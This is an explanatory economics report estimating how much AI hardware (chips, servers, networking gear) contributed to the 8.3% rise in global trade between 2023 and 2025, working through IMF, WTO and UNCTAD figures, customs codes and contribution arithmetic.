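# AI hardware and the 8.3% rise in global trade between 2023 and 2025

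## What the IMF said and what the 8.3% measures

Global trade is the sum of the goods and services that economies sell to one another. In October 2026 Silvana Tenreyro, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), noted that it had risen 8.3% between 2023 and 2025. Companies spent those years building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the chips, servers and networking gear in them (AI hardware) come from East and Southeast Asia, and the largest buyer is the United States. Equipment made in one country and installed in another counts as trade, so the building boom must account for some of the 8.3%.

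AI hardware accounts for a large part of the rise in global trade between 2023 and 2025, far more than its share of world trade would suggest. The exact percentage depends on what counts as AI hardware and what counts as trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) tracks a category it calls AI-enabling goods, which is wider than AI hardware because it also includes general electronic components and chipmaking machines. 冯 (2026), in *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, as saying that trade in these goods grew 16% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. That compounds to 52% over two years, while trade as a whole grew 8.3% by Tenreyro's figure. The comparison is loose because Staiger's percentages are in current dollars and the 8.3% most likely is not.

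### Tenreyro's remark and the October 2026 outlook

Tenreyro is the IMF's chief economist and directs its Research Department. She previously taught at the London School of Economics and sat on the Bank of England committee that sets British interest rates. The *World Economic Outlook* (2026), or WEO, is the IMF's main forecast report, which its staff publish every April and October, with shorter updates in between. Tenreyro presented the October 2026 edition, subtitled "Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices", on 13 October in Bangkok, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. The IMF's Executive Directors had discussed the text two weeks earlier, but its views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the directors or their governments.

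Her remark on trade, as reported, includes only a percentage and two years. The percentage could cover goods alone or both goods and services, and it could measure the change in dollar value or in quantities. Estimates of AI's share depend a good deal on which it is.

IMF staff list AI trade among the sources of the world economy's resilience. One of their charts is titled "AI Trade: Boom, Concentration, and Magnitude", and another covers how technology exports from South Korea and Taiwan spill over into value added. The economist Michael Roberts, who is sceptical of the Fund's optimism, quotes its view that the AI investment boom "boosted global activity and supported international trade" (Roberts (2026), in *Resilient?*). Half a year earlier, in the April *World Economic Outlook* (2026), IMF staff had called trade robust and pointed to a "brisk expansion in technology-related exports".

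The IMF's October forecast is for the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and then 3.4% in 2027. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) treats the 3.1% as an upgrade of 0.1 point, while 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, treats it as unchanged. Both are right, because the IMF trimmed its April forecast in July and restored it in October. War in the Middle East has disrupted energy supply and raised prices, while investment in AI has raised demand. Tenreyro told reporters that the two have opposite effects on activity but both push inflation up, according to RTP's *Resiliência financeira global está a "chegar ao limite" alerta economista-chefe do FMI* (2026). The IMF credits AI spending with cushioning the energy shock, according to New Vision's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).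 It also credits adjustments in the energy market, where buyers found other suppliers, drew down stocks and used less. Without those adjustments, growth in 2026 would have been 2.5%, according to an IMF estimate that Tenreyro gave at the briefing, reported by the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026). The energy shock came in 2026, so it did not affect the 8.3% rise in trade between 2023 and 2025.

### Goods and services

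Merchandise trade is cross-border trade in goods. It excludes services such as tourism, freight, banking and cloud subscriptions, which statisticians count separately and with more guesswork because they don't pass through customs.

UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, put world trade in goods and services at a record $35 trillion in 2025, according to Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026). The WTO put goods exports alone at $26.3 trillion, according to Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), which leaves roughly a quarter of the total for services. Voronoi's own chart shows $51.4 trillion for goods because it adds imports to exports, counting each shipment twice. This double counting hardly affects a growth rate, but it would distort any comparison of one country's exports with "world trade".

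AI hardware consists entirely of goods, so its share of trade is smaller when services are included. An extra $1 trillion of chip and server exports would equal 3.8% of the 2025 total for goods and 2.9% of the total for goods and services.

Growth rates for goods and services trade can also diverge quickly. In March 2026 the WTO's economists expected the volume of services trade to grow 4.8% that year and goods trade 1.9%. By October they expected goods to grow 3.9% and services 3.3%, as Xinhua's *OMC eleva a 3,9 por ciento previsión de crecimiento de comercio mundial* (2026) reports. They raised the goods forecast partly because of AI investment and lowered the services forecast because of the war in the Middle East.

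### Value and volume

Trade value is trade in current dollars. It goes up when exporters ship more, but it also goes up when the same cargo costs more, or when the dollar weakens against the currency on the invoice. Trade volume leaves price changes out, so that only quantities (and, as far as statisticians can measure it, quality) count. They get it by dividing value by an index of prices:

1 + volume growth = (1 + value growth) ÷ (1 + price growth)

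The distinction between value and volume matters little when prices are stable, but it mattered in the first half of 2026. The value of goods trade rose 15%, according to figures Staiger gave 冯, while the volume rose 3.5%, according to WTO figures reported by Xinhua. Using both figures in the formula gives a rise of about 11% in average dollar prices from a year earlier.

Oil accounts for part of the gap and shows how trade value and trade volume can move in opposite directions. Crude exports from the Middle East fell by about 24% in that half-year. Suppose a seller ships 24% fewer barrels at a 50% higher price. Revenue is then 0.76 × 1.5 = 1.14 times what it was, so trade value has risen 14% while trade volume has fallen 24%. UNCTAD's economists had this kind of effect in mind when they warned that strong nominal growth was hiding weak volumes (潘, 2026, *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量*). Higher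 memory chip prices inflate trade value in the same way.

These figures are all for 2026, and prices may have behaved quite differently in 2024 and 2025. But they show how large an error a reader could make by mistaking growth in dollars for growth in quantities.

### Two years in one percentage

Total global trade was 8.3% higher in 2025 than in 2023. That rise covers two years of growth, 2024 and 2025, an average of about 4.1% a year. The annual average is the figure to compare with forecasters' yearly rates. Comparing the 8.3% with the IMF's 3.5% for world output growth in 2025 would make trade appear to have grown more than twice as fast as the economy, when the gap between the yearly rates is closer to half a percentage point.

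Yearly totals do have an advantage over shorter comparisons, because they even out most changes in when goods are shipped. North American goods imports, for example, were 10.6% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but 5.3% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier. Staiger told 冯 that companies had rushed goods into the United States in early 2025 to get ahead of higher tariffs (front-loading), which made the first quarter of 2026 look weak by comparison. A shipment brought forward from June to February still counts in the same year, but yearly totals do not even out shipments that importers brought forward from 2026 into 2025, and the 8.3% may include some of those.

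### Which measure fits

The World Bank puts growth in the volume of global trade at 4.1% for 2024. To reach 8.3% over two years, trade would then have had to grow 4.0% in 2025:

1.041 × 1.040 = 1.083

The two rates add up to only 8.1%, and the other 0.2 points are 2025 growth on the trade added in 2024. Because all the published rates are rounded, any 2025 rate from 3.9% to 4.1% would be consistent with the 8.3% total. A rate in that range is plausible. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, a December 2026 column by three of its economists, says trade has accelerated since 2023, with AI-enabling goods as a major driver, and projects growth of 4.6% for 2026.

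So the 8.3% appears to measure growth in the volume of trade, probably in goods and services together. This also fits the IMF's usual practice, since its staff normally use the volume of goods and services when they give one number for world trade.

This is only suggestive. Nobody measured the 4.0% rate. It was inferred to make the calculation work, and a calculation with one free number can fit many interpretations. The calculation also uses a World Bank rate to explain an IMF remark, and the institutions' figures do not agree closely. For 2026, the World Bank forecasts 4.6%, UNCTAD forecasts about 4% for goods and services at constant prices, and the WTO's two forecasts are both below 4%. Some disagreement is natural because the forecasts date from different months, but gaps of half a point or more in one year make a match to a tenth of a point over two years less impressive.

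The size of the figure doesn't rule out a rise measured in dollars either. If goods exports of $26.3 trillion in 2025 were 8.3% higher than in 2023, the 2023 total would have been $24.3 trillion. The WTO's figure for 2023 was about $24 trillion, which makes the rise in dollars closer to 10%, close to 8.3% but not a match. UNCTAD's $35 trillion total doesn't help, because it is rounded to the nearest trillion and could be off by up to 1.4% in either direction, a sixth of the rise in question.

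The WEO's figures for growth in world trade volume would settle whether the 8.3% measures volume. If the rates for 2024 and 2025 compound to 8.3%, Tenreyro was speaking of volume. Until they are checked, volume is the more likely reading, with perhaps a 75% chance of being correct.

A calculation of AI's share has to measure the growth of AI-enabling goods and the world total either both in dollars or both in volume, and both figures have to refer to the same total, with or without services. Dividing the dollar growth of AI-enabling goods by a world total that has grown 8.3% therefore does not give AI's share.

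### 2023 as a starting point

The volume of global trade rose by only about 0.3% in 2023. The 8.3% rise therefore starts from a year in which trade had stalled, which makes the growth that followed look stronger.

Measured from 2022 instead of 2023, average growth falls from 4.1% a year to 2.8%, because trade grew only 0.3% in 2023. The total rise over those three years is 8.6% (1.003 × 1.083 = 1.086). If trade had grown 3% in 2023 and still reached the same level in 2025, the rise from 2023 to 2025 would have been 5.5%.

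The recovery was still real, and it came despite reasons to expect trade to keep stagnating. The IMF observed in 2025 that new measures that year had raised US tariff rates to levels not seen in a century. But some of the 8.3% is probably ordinary catching up after a flat year, which would have happened even without a data center boom.

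## Which traded goods count as AI hardware

Customs records have no category for AI. Customs offices classify goods using codes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification of traded goods. These codes are based on the type of good and seldom on who will use it, so a processor for a data center and one for a cash register can have the same code. Estimating trade in AI hardware therefore means choosing a set of HS codes and adding up the declared value of everything under them, and the total depends on which codes are included.

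An HS code gets more specific with each pair of digits. Chapter 85 is electrical equipment, heading 8542 is integrated circuits (chips), and subheading 8542.31 is processors and controllers. The international codes stop at six digits, and about 5,600 of them cover all traded goods. Countries may add their own digits (the United States uses ten in all), but these differ between countries, so statisticians can't use them to calculate world totals.

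### One server, seven codes

The parts of an AI server cross several borders before assembly. A typical route to an American data center starts in the Netherlands and Japan, runs through Taiwan and South Korea, and often ends with assembly in Taiwan or Mexico.

| What crosses the border | HS code | What else goes under that code |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine for making chips | 8486.20 | Machines for making phone and car chips |
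| Blank silicon wafer | 3818.00 | Wafers for solar cells |
| High-bandwidth memory | 8542.32 | Memory for phones and laptops |
| Packaged AI processor | 8542.31 | Processors for cars and appliances |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 | Graphics cards for games, other computer parts |
| Finished server | 8471.50 | Desktop computers sold without a screen |
| Network switch | 8517.62 | Home Wi-Fi routers |

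A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto silicon. A chip factory uses it for years to make all kinds of chips, and no part of it ends up in a server, but trade figures include its full price in the year it ships. A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon on which the factory builds a few dozen large processors at a time.

A packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data at the speed the processor needs. The memory leaves its maker under its own customs code, but once packaged it is classified with the processor under 8542.31, which covers processors "whether or not combined with memories". An assembler mounts the package on a board, puts several boards into a server, and stacks the servers in a rack with network switches. A rack shipped as a complete system may fall under 8471.49 instead of 8471.50.

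Each time goods cross a border, trade statistics count their full value, including the value of parts that crossed earlier. In an invented example of a small server with one processor, the memory costs $4,000 when it ships to the packaging plant, the packaged processor $20,000, the board $25,000 and the finished server $30,000. Recorded trade then totals $79,000 for a machine that cost its final buyer $30,000. Other goods with long supply chains are also counted repeatedly, but AI hardware crosses more borders than most goods do, so its share of trade is larger than its share of final buyers' spending. This repeated counting distorts growth rates less, because if spending on servers doubles and the route stays the same, the $79,000 doubles too.

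### The published lists

The most widely used list comes from an annex to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, which gives a short reason for each six-digit code. The list covers semiconductors, servers, telecommunications equipment and about 100 other products, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*.

Many of those products are only indirectly connected to data centers. The raw materials include pure silicon (2804.61), argon, oxygen and palladium, and the chemicals include hydrofluoric acid, which chipmakers use to clean and etch wafers. The intermediate inputs include processors, computer parts, graphics cards, solid-state storage (8523.51) and optical fibre (9001.10), but also plugs and sockets, vacuum pumps, fans, rubber seals and plastic boxes. Code 6211.43, which covers women's track suits and other garments of man-made fibre, is included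 because workers in chip factories wear cleanroom clothing.

The WTO calls the list of AI-related goods non-exhaustive. Each entry makes sense, since a chip factory does need argon and clean overalls. But the list covers what AI needs, and estimating AI's part in trade growth requires knowing what AI buyers ordered.

The WTO's *AI-Enabling Products* (2025), a public, downloadable dataset, lists the codes in both the 2017 and 2022 editions of the HS. Researchers need both because the 2022 edition split some codes and merged others, and countries adopted it at different times.

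Other institutions mostly use the WTO's definition or one close to it. HSBC's *Trade without AI* uses the WTO's definition. The World Bank economists use the WTO's term, "AI-enabling goods", and its data, so they probably use its list as well. UNCTAD uses its own terms, "AI-related products" and "AI-enabling hardware". Nation Thailand reports that UNCTAD compared China's imports of AI-related technology with those in more than 5,000 other product categories. Since the whole system has some 5,600 codes, this suggests that UNCTAD works at the six-digit level and that its AI group has a few hundred codes at most.

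The IMF's 8.3% figure covers all trade, so it doesn't depend on which goods count as AI hardware. The IMF staff's chart of AI trade does, and the notes to the chart give the product codes it includes. Those codes determine whether an IMF share can be compared with a WTO share, because two institutions can use the same term for groups of goods of very different sizes.

### Goods that a list gets wrong

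Trendflows' *How the AI Build-Out Rewired Global Goods Trade in 2025* includes "advanced memory" in its description of the WTO's basket, but no six-digit code separates advanced memory from ordinary memory. A list that includes 8542.32, the code for memory chips, therefore counts a chip bound for a phone factory as AI hardware. This overstates the amount of AI trade, and for 2023 to 2025 it also overstates the growth. Demand for electronics was weak in 2022 and 2023, and the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (March 2026) attributes the rising share of AI-enabling goods partly to a rebound from that slump. Phone and laptop makers who restocked in 2024 added to the measured growth in AI trade, even though their purchases weren't for AI.

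Catch-all codes are a bigger problem. Code 3926.90 is on the WTO's list because semiconductors are shipped in plastic packaging, but it covers most plastic articles that have no code of their own. Palladium is listed for its use in electronic components, though carmakers buy most of the world's supply for catalytic converters. Including these goods substantially inflates the measured value of AI trade. Their effect on its growth depends on how the plastics and car markets moved that year.

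Laptops can be separated from servers if the list of goods uses six-digit codes. Both fall under heading 8471, so an estimate that includes the whole heading counts all laptops as AI hardware, but portable computers have their own six-digit code, 8471.30. Similarly, smartphones share heading 8517 with network switches but have a different subheading. Desktop computers are harder to separate because desktop towers and servers are both processing units, and both can be classified under 8471.50. That code also includes ordinary servers that run payroll or e-mail, so even a six-digit list overcounts AI hardware.

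A list limited to chips, servers and networking gear undercounts AI hardware because it leaves out power and cooling equipment. A large data center needs transformers (heading 8504) to bring grid electricity down to a usable voltage, and chillers (8418.69) to carry off heat. Adding their codes would overcount instead, since most transformers go to electricity grids and factories, and heading 8504 also covers phone chargers. The WTO's list includes fans and heat exchangers because chip factories use them. Heat exchangers for liquid-cooled server racks are counted only because they have the same code.

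In its breakdown of US imports, the WTO removes the listed codes from the chapters for machinery (84) and electrical goods (85) and labels the rest "non-AI machinery" and "non-AI electronics". A data-center transformer whose code is not on the list therefore counts as non-AI electronics, even if a hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud companies that buy most AI data-center equipment) ordered it.

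None of these lists includes cloud services. When a German company rents computing power in an American data center, the rental counts as a US export of computer services. The WTO estimates that worldwide exports of computer services, including those unrelated to AI, were $1.22 trillion in 2025. Excluding cloud services is correct for a measure of hardware, but it undercounts AI's effect on total trade in goods and services. Downloaded software is also missing from customs data, although the WTO's estimates of AI investment include software.

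The similar term "AI-enabled" describes services, such as consulting or programming, that firms produce with some help from AI. The WTO estimates that the European Union exported over $525 billion of these services in 2024, based on survey data on how many firms use AI. They hardly overlap with AI-enabling goods, and adding the two figures together would be misleading.

### How much the errors matter

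The harm from wrongly including a good on the list depends on which figure the list is used to calculate. A group's contribution to trade growth is its earlier share of trade times its growth rate, or equivalently its dollar increase divided by the earlier total. A good whose trade stays flat therefore adds nothing to the contribution.

Suppose world trade is $1,000, including $100 of servers, and trade in servers rises to $150. Servers started with a 10% share, grew 50% and contributed 5 percentage points to the growth in world trade. If the list of AI hardware also includes $100 of pumps, whose trade does not change, the group's starting share doubles to 20% and its growth halves to 25%, but its contribution is still 5 points.

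The pumps and overalls on the WTO's list make AI hardware's share of world trade look too high and its growth rate too low, but these errors largely cancel in the estimate of AI hardware's contribution to trade growth. Goods that grew quickly for reasons other than AI do distort that estimate, and phone memory is probably the main one. Goods missing from the list distort it only if trade in them grew, as it presumably did for data-center transformers.

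Different lists of AI hardware can give similar estimates of its contribution to trade growth. UNCTAD estimates that AI-enabling hardware contributed 6.8 percentage points to growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026, as 潘 reports. The WTO's figures for the same half-year imply about 7.1 points (47% of a 15% rise in value). The similarity suggests that both lists include the same fast-growing goods, but it is little evidence of how many slow-growing ones each contains.

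### A shorter WTO list in 2026

The WTO seems to have narrowed its list between its March and October 2026 reports. The evidence is in the published figures. In October 2025 the WTO had put AI-related goods at 15% of world trade in the first half of that year, according to PYMNTS. A year later it gave figures from which one can work out the share for the same six months. AI-enabling goods grew 67% in the first half of 2026 and supplied 47% of the growth in goods trade, which rose 15% in value, as Staiger told 冯. The contribution formula then gives:

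share in the first half of 2025 × 67% = 47% × 15%

share in the first half of 2025 = 10.5%

So the share for the same half-year went from 15% to 10.5%, as if about three-tenths of the goods had dropped out.

The reported growth rate also changed. In March the WTO reported that trade in AI-enabling goods had grown 21.9% in 2025, from $3.43 trillion to $4.18 trillion. By October the figure for 2025 was Staiger's 31%. A different selection of countries could hardly have caused the increase, because North America, at 32.4%, was the only big region above 31% in the March data. Asia's trade in these goods grew 24.3% and Europe's 10.6%. Late revisions to national data may account for some of the gap, but removing slow-growing goods from the list would account for both the lower share and the higher growth.

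Estimates for 2026 also vary. HSBC, using the WTO's definition, puts AI-enabling goods at nearly 20% of goods trade in 2026, whereas Staiger told 冯 that they were under 15%. 潘 reports a WTO forecast of 15% for the year, almost double the share in 2025. The doubling looks exaggerated, because 67% growth in these goods, with total trade up 15%, would raise their share by less than half. 潘's account also contradicts the March report, in which the share was already close to 17% by the end of 2025.

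Neither 冯 nor the Associated Press report *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (Keaten, 2026) mentions a change of list, and the WTO download page gives 2025 as the year of the last modification. The narrowing is therefore an inference, perhaps 90% likely to be right.

By a rough calculation, the WTO removed about a third of the trade on its March list but kept nearly nine-tenths of the dollar growth. If the 10.5% share held for all of 2025, the narrower group was worth about $2.8 trillion that year. It had grown 31% from $2.1 trillion in 2024, a rise of roughly $0.65 trillion, compared with $0.75 trillion for the March list. The dropped goods were thus worth some $1.4 trillion in 2025 and had grown by about 8%, close to the 7% for all goods trade. That growth rate fits pumps, plastics and chemicals much better than servers.

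For a series from 2023 to 2025, it is only safe to chain together growth rates from a single report, because dollar totals from different reports may not be comparable. The *World Trade Report* gave $2.3 trillion for 2023, a figure that Trendflows quotes, and the March report gave $3.43 trillion for 2024. Together they imply growth of 49% in 2024, while Staiger gives 16%. Both totals use the annex list, so the discrepancy must have another cause, perhaps which countries' records the WTO used or how it treated trade within the European Union. The $2.3 trillion doesn't match the narrower list either, since working back from later figures for that list gives about $1.8 trillion for 2023.

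An analyst could narrow the list further than the WTO did, to only accelerator boards and servers (codes 8473.30, 8471.49 and 8471.50). This would exclude phone memory and solar wafers, and count the processor and its memory fewer times on their way to the data center. It would also exclude network switches and all the chips and chipmaking machines that companies traded because of AI orders. Gaming cards and office computers would still be included, since no six-digit code covers only AI servers.

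## How much of the rise came from AI hardware

AI-enabling goods accounted for about 40% to 45% of the growth in the dollar value of goods trade between 2023 and 2025, and about a quarter of the growth in goods and services trade combined. The WTO's longer and shorter lists of these goods give nearly the same results. AI hardware's own share is probably somewhat smaller, since both lists also include other goods.

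In the reported remark, Tenreyro did not say how much of the 8.3% rise came from AI. The IMF staff's chart of AI trade presumably shows the size of that trade, since its title includes the word "magnitude". Estimating how much those goods contributed to growth also requires growth rates, and the WTO publishes the most complete set.

### The contribution formula

If *s* is a group's share of trade in the starting year, *g* its growth rate and *G* the growth rate of all trade, then:

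contribution = s × g

share of the rise = s × g ÷ G

The contribution is in percentage points, and the contributions of all groups add up to *G*.

The WTO's March 2026 report has everything the formula needs for 2025. AI-enabling goods made up about 14% of goods trade in 2024 and grew 21.9% the next year, while all goods trade grew 7.2%:

14% × 21.9% = 3.1 points

3.1 ÷ 7.2 = 43%

The WTO's own figure is 42%, and the gap comes from rounding the share to 14%.

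A two-year calculation needs one more step. The contribution for 2024 is a percentage of trade in 2023, but the contribution for 2025 is a percentage of trade in 2024, which was a little larger. To add them, one first has to restate the 2025 figure as a percentage of 2023 trade:

two-year contribution = 2024 contribution + (1 + 2024 growth of all trade) × 2025 contribution

### Goods trade from 2023 to 2025

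The value of goods trade rose only 2.4% in 2024. In the WTO's breakdown, goods outside its AI list contributed 1.0 point, which leaves 1.4 points for AI-enabling goods. (Adding up its separate figures for Asia, North America and Europe gives 1.6 instead, a difference that rounding could explain.) In 2025, 42% of a 7.2% rise comes to 3.0 points. Over the two years:

1.4 + 1.024 × 3.0 = 4.5 points

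Trade in all goods grew 9.8% between 2023 and 2025 (1.024 × 1.072 = 1.098). AI-enabling goods contributed 4.5 percentage points of that growth, or 46% (4.5 ÷ 9.8).

The dollar totals give almost the same result. Working back from the 2025 total puts world goods trade in 2023 at about $24.1 trillion. AI-enabling goods made up around 13% of that, or some $3.1 trillion, and reached $4.18 trillion by 2025. Their rise of $1.05 trillion was 45% of the $2.35 trillion rise for all goods. Both calculations use the same WTO data, so their agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic. The result is sensitive to the 13% figure, which is rounded. If the true share in 2023 was 12.5%, AI-enabling goods supplied 50% of the rise, and if it was 13.5%, they supplied 40%.

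The contribution of AI-enabling goods to trade growth more than doubled, from 1.4 percentage points in 2024 to 3.0 in 2025. Their share of growth fell from nearly 60% to 42% because trade in everything else recovered even faster, and its contribution rose from 1.0 point to 4.2. The 2024 share is sensitive to small errors because trade grew only 2.4% that year, so an error of a tenth of a point in the AI contribution changes the share by four percentage points.

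AI's share of trade growth was steady during 2025. AI-enabling goods contributed 2.6 of the 6.1 percentage points of growth in the first half (43%) and 3.5 of 8.3 in the second (42%). The first-half share matches the WTO's October 2025 estimate, which PYMNTS reported at the time, so five months of data revisions evidently made little difference to it.

### The same calculation with the shorter list

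The 13% share for 2023 is based on the long list in the March report, whereas the two-year growth of 52% in Staiger's October 2026 figures appears to be based on a shorter one. Multiplying the two therefore gives a wrong estimate of AI hardware's contribution, at almost 7 points, or 69% of the rise in goods trade.

The mistake is clear even without knowing which goods are on either list. If goods that made up 13% of trade had grown 52% while all trade grew 9.8%, they would have reached 18% of trade by 2025. But Staiger told 冯 that AI-enabling goods made up less than 15% of goods trade in the first half of 2026, after growing another 67%.

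By the estimate above, goods on the shorter list were worth about $2.8 trillion in 2025, which implies about $1.8 trillion in 2023, or 7.6% of goods trade. Multiplying that 7.6% share by the goods' 52% growth gives a contribution of about 4 percentage points, or 40% of the rise.

| | Long list (March 2026) | Short list (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2023 | $3.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
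| Value in 2025 | $4.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Growth over two years | 34% | 52% |
| Share of goods trade in 2023 | 13% | 7.6% |
| Contribution to goods trade growth | 4.5 points | 4 points |
| Share of the rise in goods trade | about 45% | about 40% |

The two columns start from very different values, but both increase by roughly $1 trillion, so that is a fairly safe estimate of how much trade in AI-enabling goods grew.

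The short-list column is less certain than the long-list column because it applies the share inferred for the first half of 2025 to the whole year, even though AI trade was growing faster than other trade. A full-year share of 11% instead of 10.5% would raise AI's part of the rise from 40% to 42%.

### Adding services

The 8.3% probably covers services as well as goods, and the WTO's volume figures make that reading a little more likely. The WTO put growth in the volume of goods trade at 2.7% for 2024 and, in March, at 4.6% for 2025. By October it had cut the 2025 figure to 4.2%, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). Goods alone therefore grew 7.0% to 7.4% over two years. Services grew much faster, by 7.8% and then 5.3%, or 13.5% in all. With services at a quarter of the total, goods and services together grew:

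0.75 × 7.0% + 0.25 × 13.5% = 8.6%

The unrevised goods figure gives 8.9%. Tenreyro's 8.3% is closer to either of these than to the figures for goods alone, but not close enough to be conclusive.

AI-enabling goods' share of the rise is considerably smaller when services are included. Exports of commercial services grew 10% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, reaching $9.56 trillion, about $1.5 trillion more than in 2023. Trade in goods and services together therefore rose by about $3.85 trillion. AI-enabling goods account for $0.95 trillion to $1.05 trillion of that increase, or 25% to 27%.

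Counting cloud rentals and other computer services as AI trade would make only a modest difference. Exports of computer services grew 12% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, a total rise of about $0.24 trillion. Even if all of that increase were due to AI, which it surely wasn't, AI would account for only 31% to 33% of the growth in goods and services trade.

All of these shares are in dollars. Xinhua's *WTO says global goods trade growth exceeds expectations in Q1* (2026) reports that the WTO had no data on the volume of trade in AI-enabling goods when it published its figures for early 2026, so there are no equivalent shares by volume. If AI-enabling goods had the same share of growth by volume as in dollars, they would account for about 2 of the 8.3 points. The true figure is higher if hardware prices rose less than other prices, and lower if they rose more.

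### What the rest of trade did

One group of goods can account for more than 100% of the growth in trade, because falling trade in other goods offsets part of the increase. American imports in 2025 are an extreme case. The WTO calculates that AI-enabling goods contributed 5.4 percentage points to a total rise of 4.4%, a share of 123%. Imports of all other goods fell slightly, which subtracted 1.0 point.

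World trade shows a weaker version of the same effect. The value of trade in fuels fell 6% in 2024 and another 10% in 2025 (on data for January to November), mostly because prices fell. If fuels made up 12% of goods trade in 2023, this two-year fall of 15% took about 1.8 points off total growth. On that assumption, if fuel trade had stayed flat, goods trade would have grown 11.6% instead of 9.8%, and AI's share of the rise would have been 34% to 39% with the same shipments of chips and servers.

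Growth in gold and medicine trade lowered AI hardware's share of the 2025 rise. Trade in gold rose by almost 50% in the first eleven months of the year, as its price climbed and investors looked for safety. Imports of hormones for obesity and diabetes drugs also jumped. Precious metals, pharmaceuticals and organic chemicals together supplied at least 2 points of the year's 7.2% rise in goods trade. AI-enabling goods supplied 3.0 points, or 42% of the rise, which left at most 2.2 points for the thousands of other products. If precious metals, pharmaceuticals and organic chemicals are excluded as special cases, AI-enabling goods account for about 58% of the remaining growth.

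The contribution in percentage points is the better figure to remember because it depends only on the size of AI trade and how fast it grew, so changes in oil or gold trade don't affect it.

### Chips, servers and other equipment

The WTO's published totals for AI-enabling goods don't separate chips from servers, but its older product groups partly do. One of these groups, office and telecommunications equipment, covers computers (including servers) and their parts, network gear, phones and electronic components, which are mostly chips. The table shows growth in dollar value from the WTO's March report. The 2025 figures cover January to November, except for the total for all goods.

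| Product group | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and telecommunications equipment | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| Electronic components only | 6% | 12% | 19% |
| Other machinery | 2% | 9% | 11% |
| All goods | 2.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% |

Components grew more slowly than the group they belong to, so the group's other products (computers, parts, network gear and phones) must together have grown by more than 30%. They grew 35% if components made up a third of the group in 2023, and 41% if components made up half. Under these assumptions, components supplied between a fifth and a third of the group's dollar increase, and the other products supplied the rest.

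Customs codes partly explain this result, which is surprising for a boom that most people associate with chips. Once an AI processor is on a board or in a server, its value is recorded under machines and computer parts, even though the chip accounts for most of the price. The figures therefore show the form in which hardware crossed borders, but not how much of the money was for chips.

The other part of the explanation is probably that most components have nothing to do with AI. Chips for cars, appliances and phones far outnumber AI processors, and makers of those products had a slow 2024. The short list's growth of 52% is consistent with this. If half of its trade in 2023 consisted of components that grew at the general rate of 19%, the other half must have grown by 85%. AI servers and accelerator boards are the most likely source of that faster growth, though no published total for them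 confirms it.

These older groups also allow a rough check on the 4 to 4.5 points, since nobody chose them with AI in mind. Trade in office and telecommunications equipment grew 30%. If it made up a tenth of goods trade in 2023, it contributed 3 points, or about 30% of the rise. The AI lists should give a higher figure because they also include chipmaking machines, chemicals and other supplies, though the older group includes all phones and laptops. The estimates are close enough that a gross error in the AI lists is unlikely.

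There is very little evidence on how much power and cooling equipment contributed. Transformers and chillers fall under "other machinery", where growth rose from 2% to 9%. Data centers may have contributed to that increase, but the group also includes farm machines, turbines and chip-factory equipment. US figures suggest that the effect was modest. US imports of machinery and electronics outside the AI list fell in 2025, so any increase in transformers for data centers was smaller than the declines in other products.

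### Published estimates for 2025 and 2026

The best-known estimates of AI's contribution to trade growth cover periods other than 2023 to 2025. Those in the table are all in dollars and include only goods.

| Estimate | Period | Goods counted | Contribution | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, October 2025 | First half of 2025 | Long list | 2.6 points | 43% |
| WTO, March 2026 | 2025 | Long list | 3.0 points | 42% |
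| WTO, October 2026 | First half of 2026 | Short list | about 7 points | 47% |
| UNCTAD, 2026 | First half of 2026 | UNCTAD's own group | 6.8 points | about 45% |

The contributions in the WTO rows are calculated from the WTO's published shares and growth rates. UNCTAD's share is the 6.8 points divided by the WTO's 15% for all goods. UNCTAD put AI goods' contribution a decade earlier at 0.2 points.

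The WTO and UNCTAD figures for 2026 agree even more closely than they appear to. Staiger's statement that AI-enabling goods were under 15% of goods trade allows a second calculation. Take 14.8% as their share in the first half of 2026. They had grown 67% while all goods trade grew 15%, so a year earlier their share was:

14.8% × 1.15 ÷ 1.67 = 10.2%

and their contribution was:

10.2% × 67% = 6.8 points

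That contribution of 6.8 points is exactly UNCTAD's figure. It is 45% of a 15% rise, not 47%, but rounding can account for the difference. If goods trade grew 14.5%, which the WTO would also round to 15%, the contribution is still 6.8 points and its share of the rise is 47%. The 14.8% is only an assumption, chosen to fit "under 15%", but any share from 14.7% to 14.9% gives a contribution that rounds to 6.8 or 6.9 points. UNCTAD and the WTO probably rely on much the same customs records, so their figures could share the same errors.

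UNCTAD's economists call the contribution of AI products disproportionately large, according to *2.6%！联合国贸发会议预测，2026年全球GDP增长将放缓* (程, 2026). By the figures above, goods that made up a tenth of trade accounted for nearly half of its growth. The World Bank calls AI-enabling goods a "major driver" of trade since 2023, which is consistent with any of the percentages in the table.

Reuters specifies that the 47% is a share of growth in the value of trade. The Associated Press story by Keaten gives it right after reporting that goods trade grew 3.5% in the first half of 2026, which is growth in volume, so it is easy to apply the 47% to the wrong number. Taking 47% of 3.5% would put AI's contribution at 1.6 points, less than a quarter of its actual contribution to growth in dollar value.

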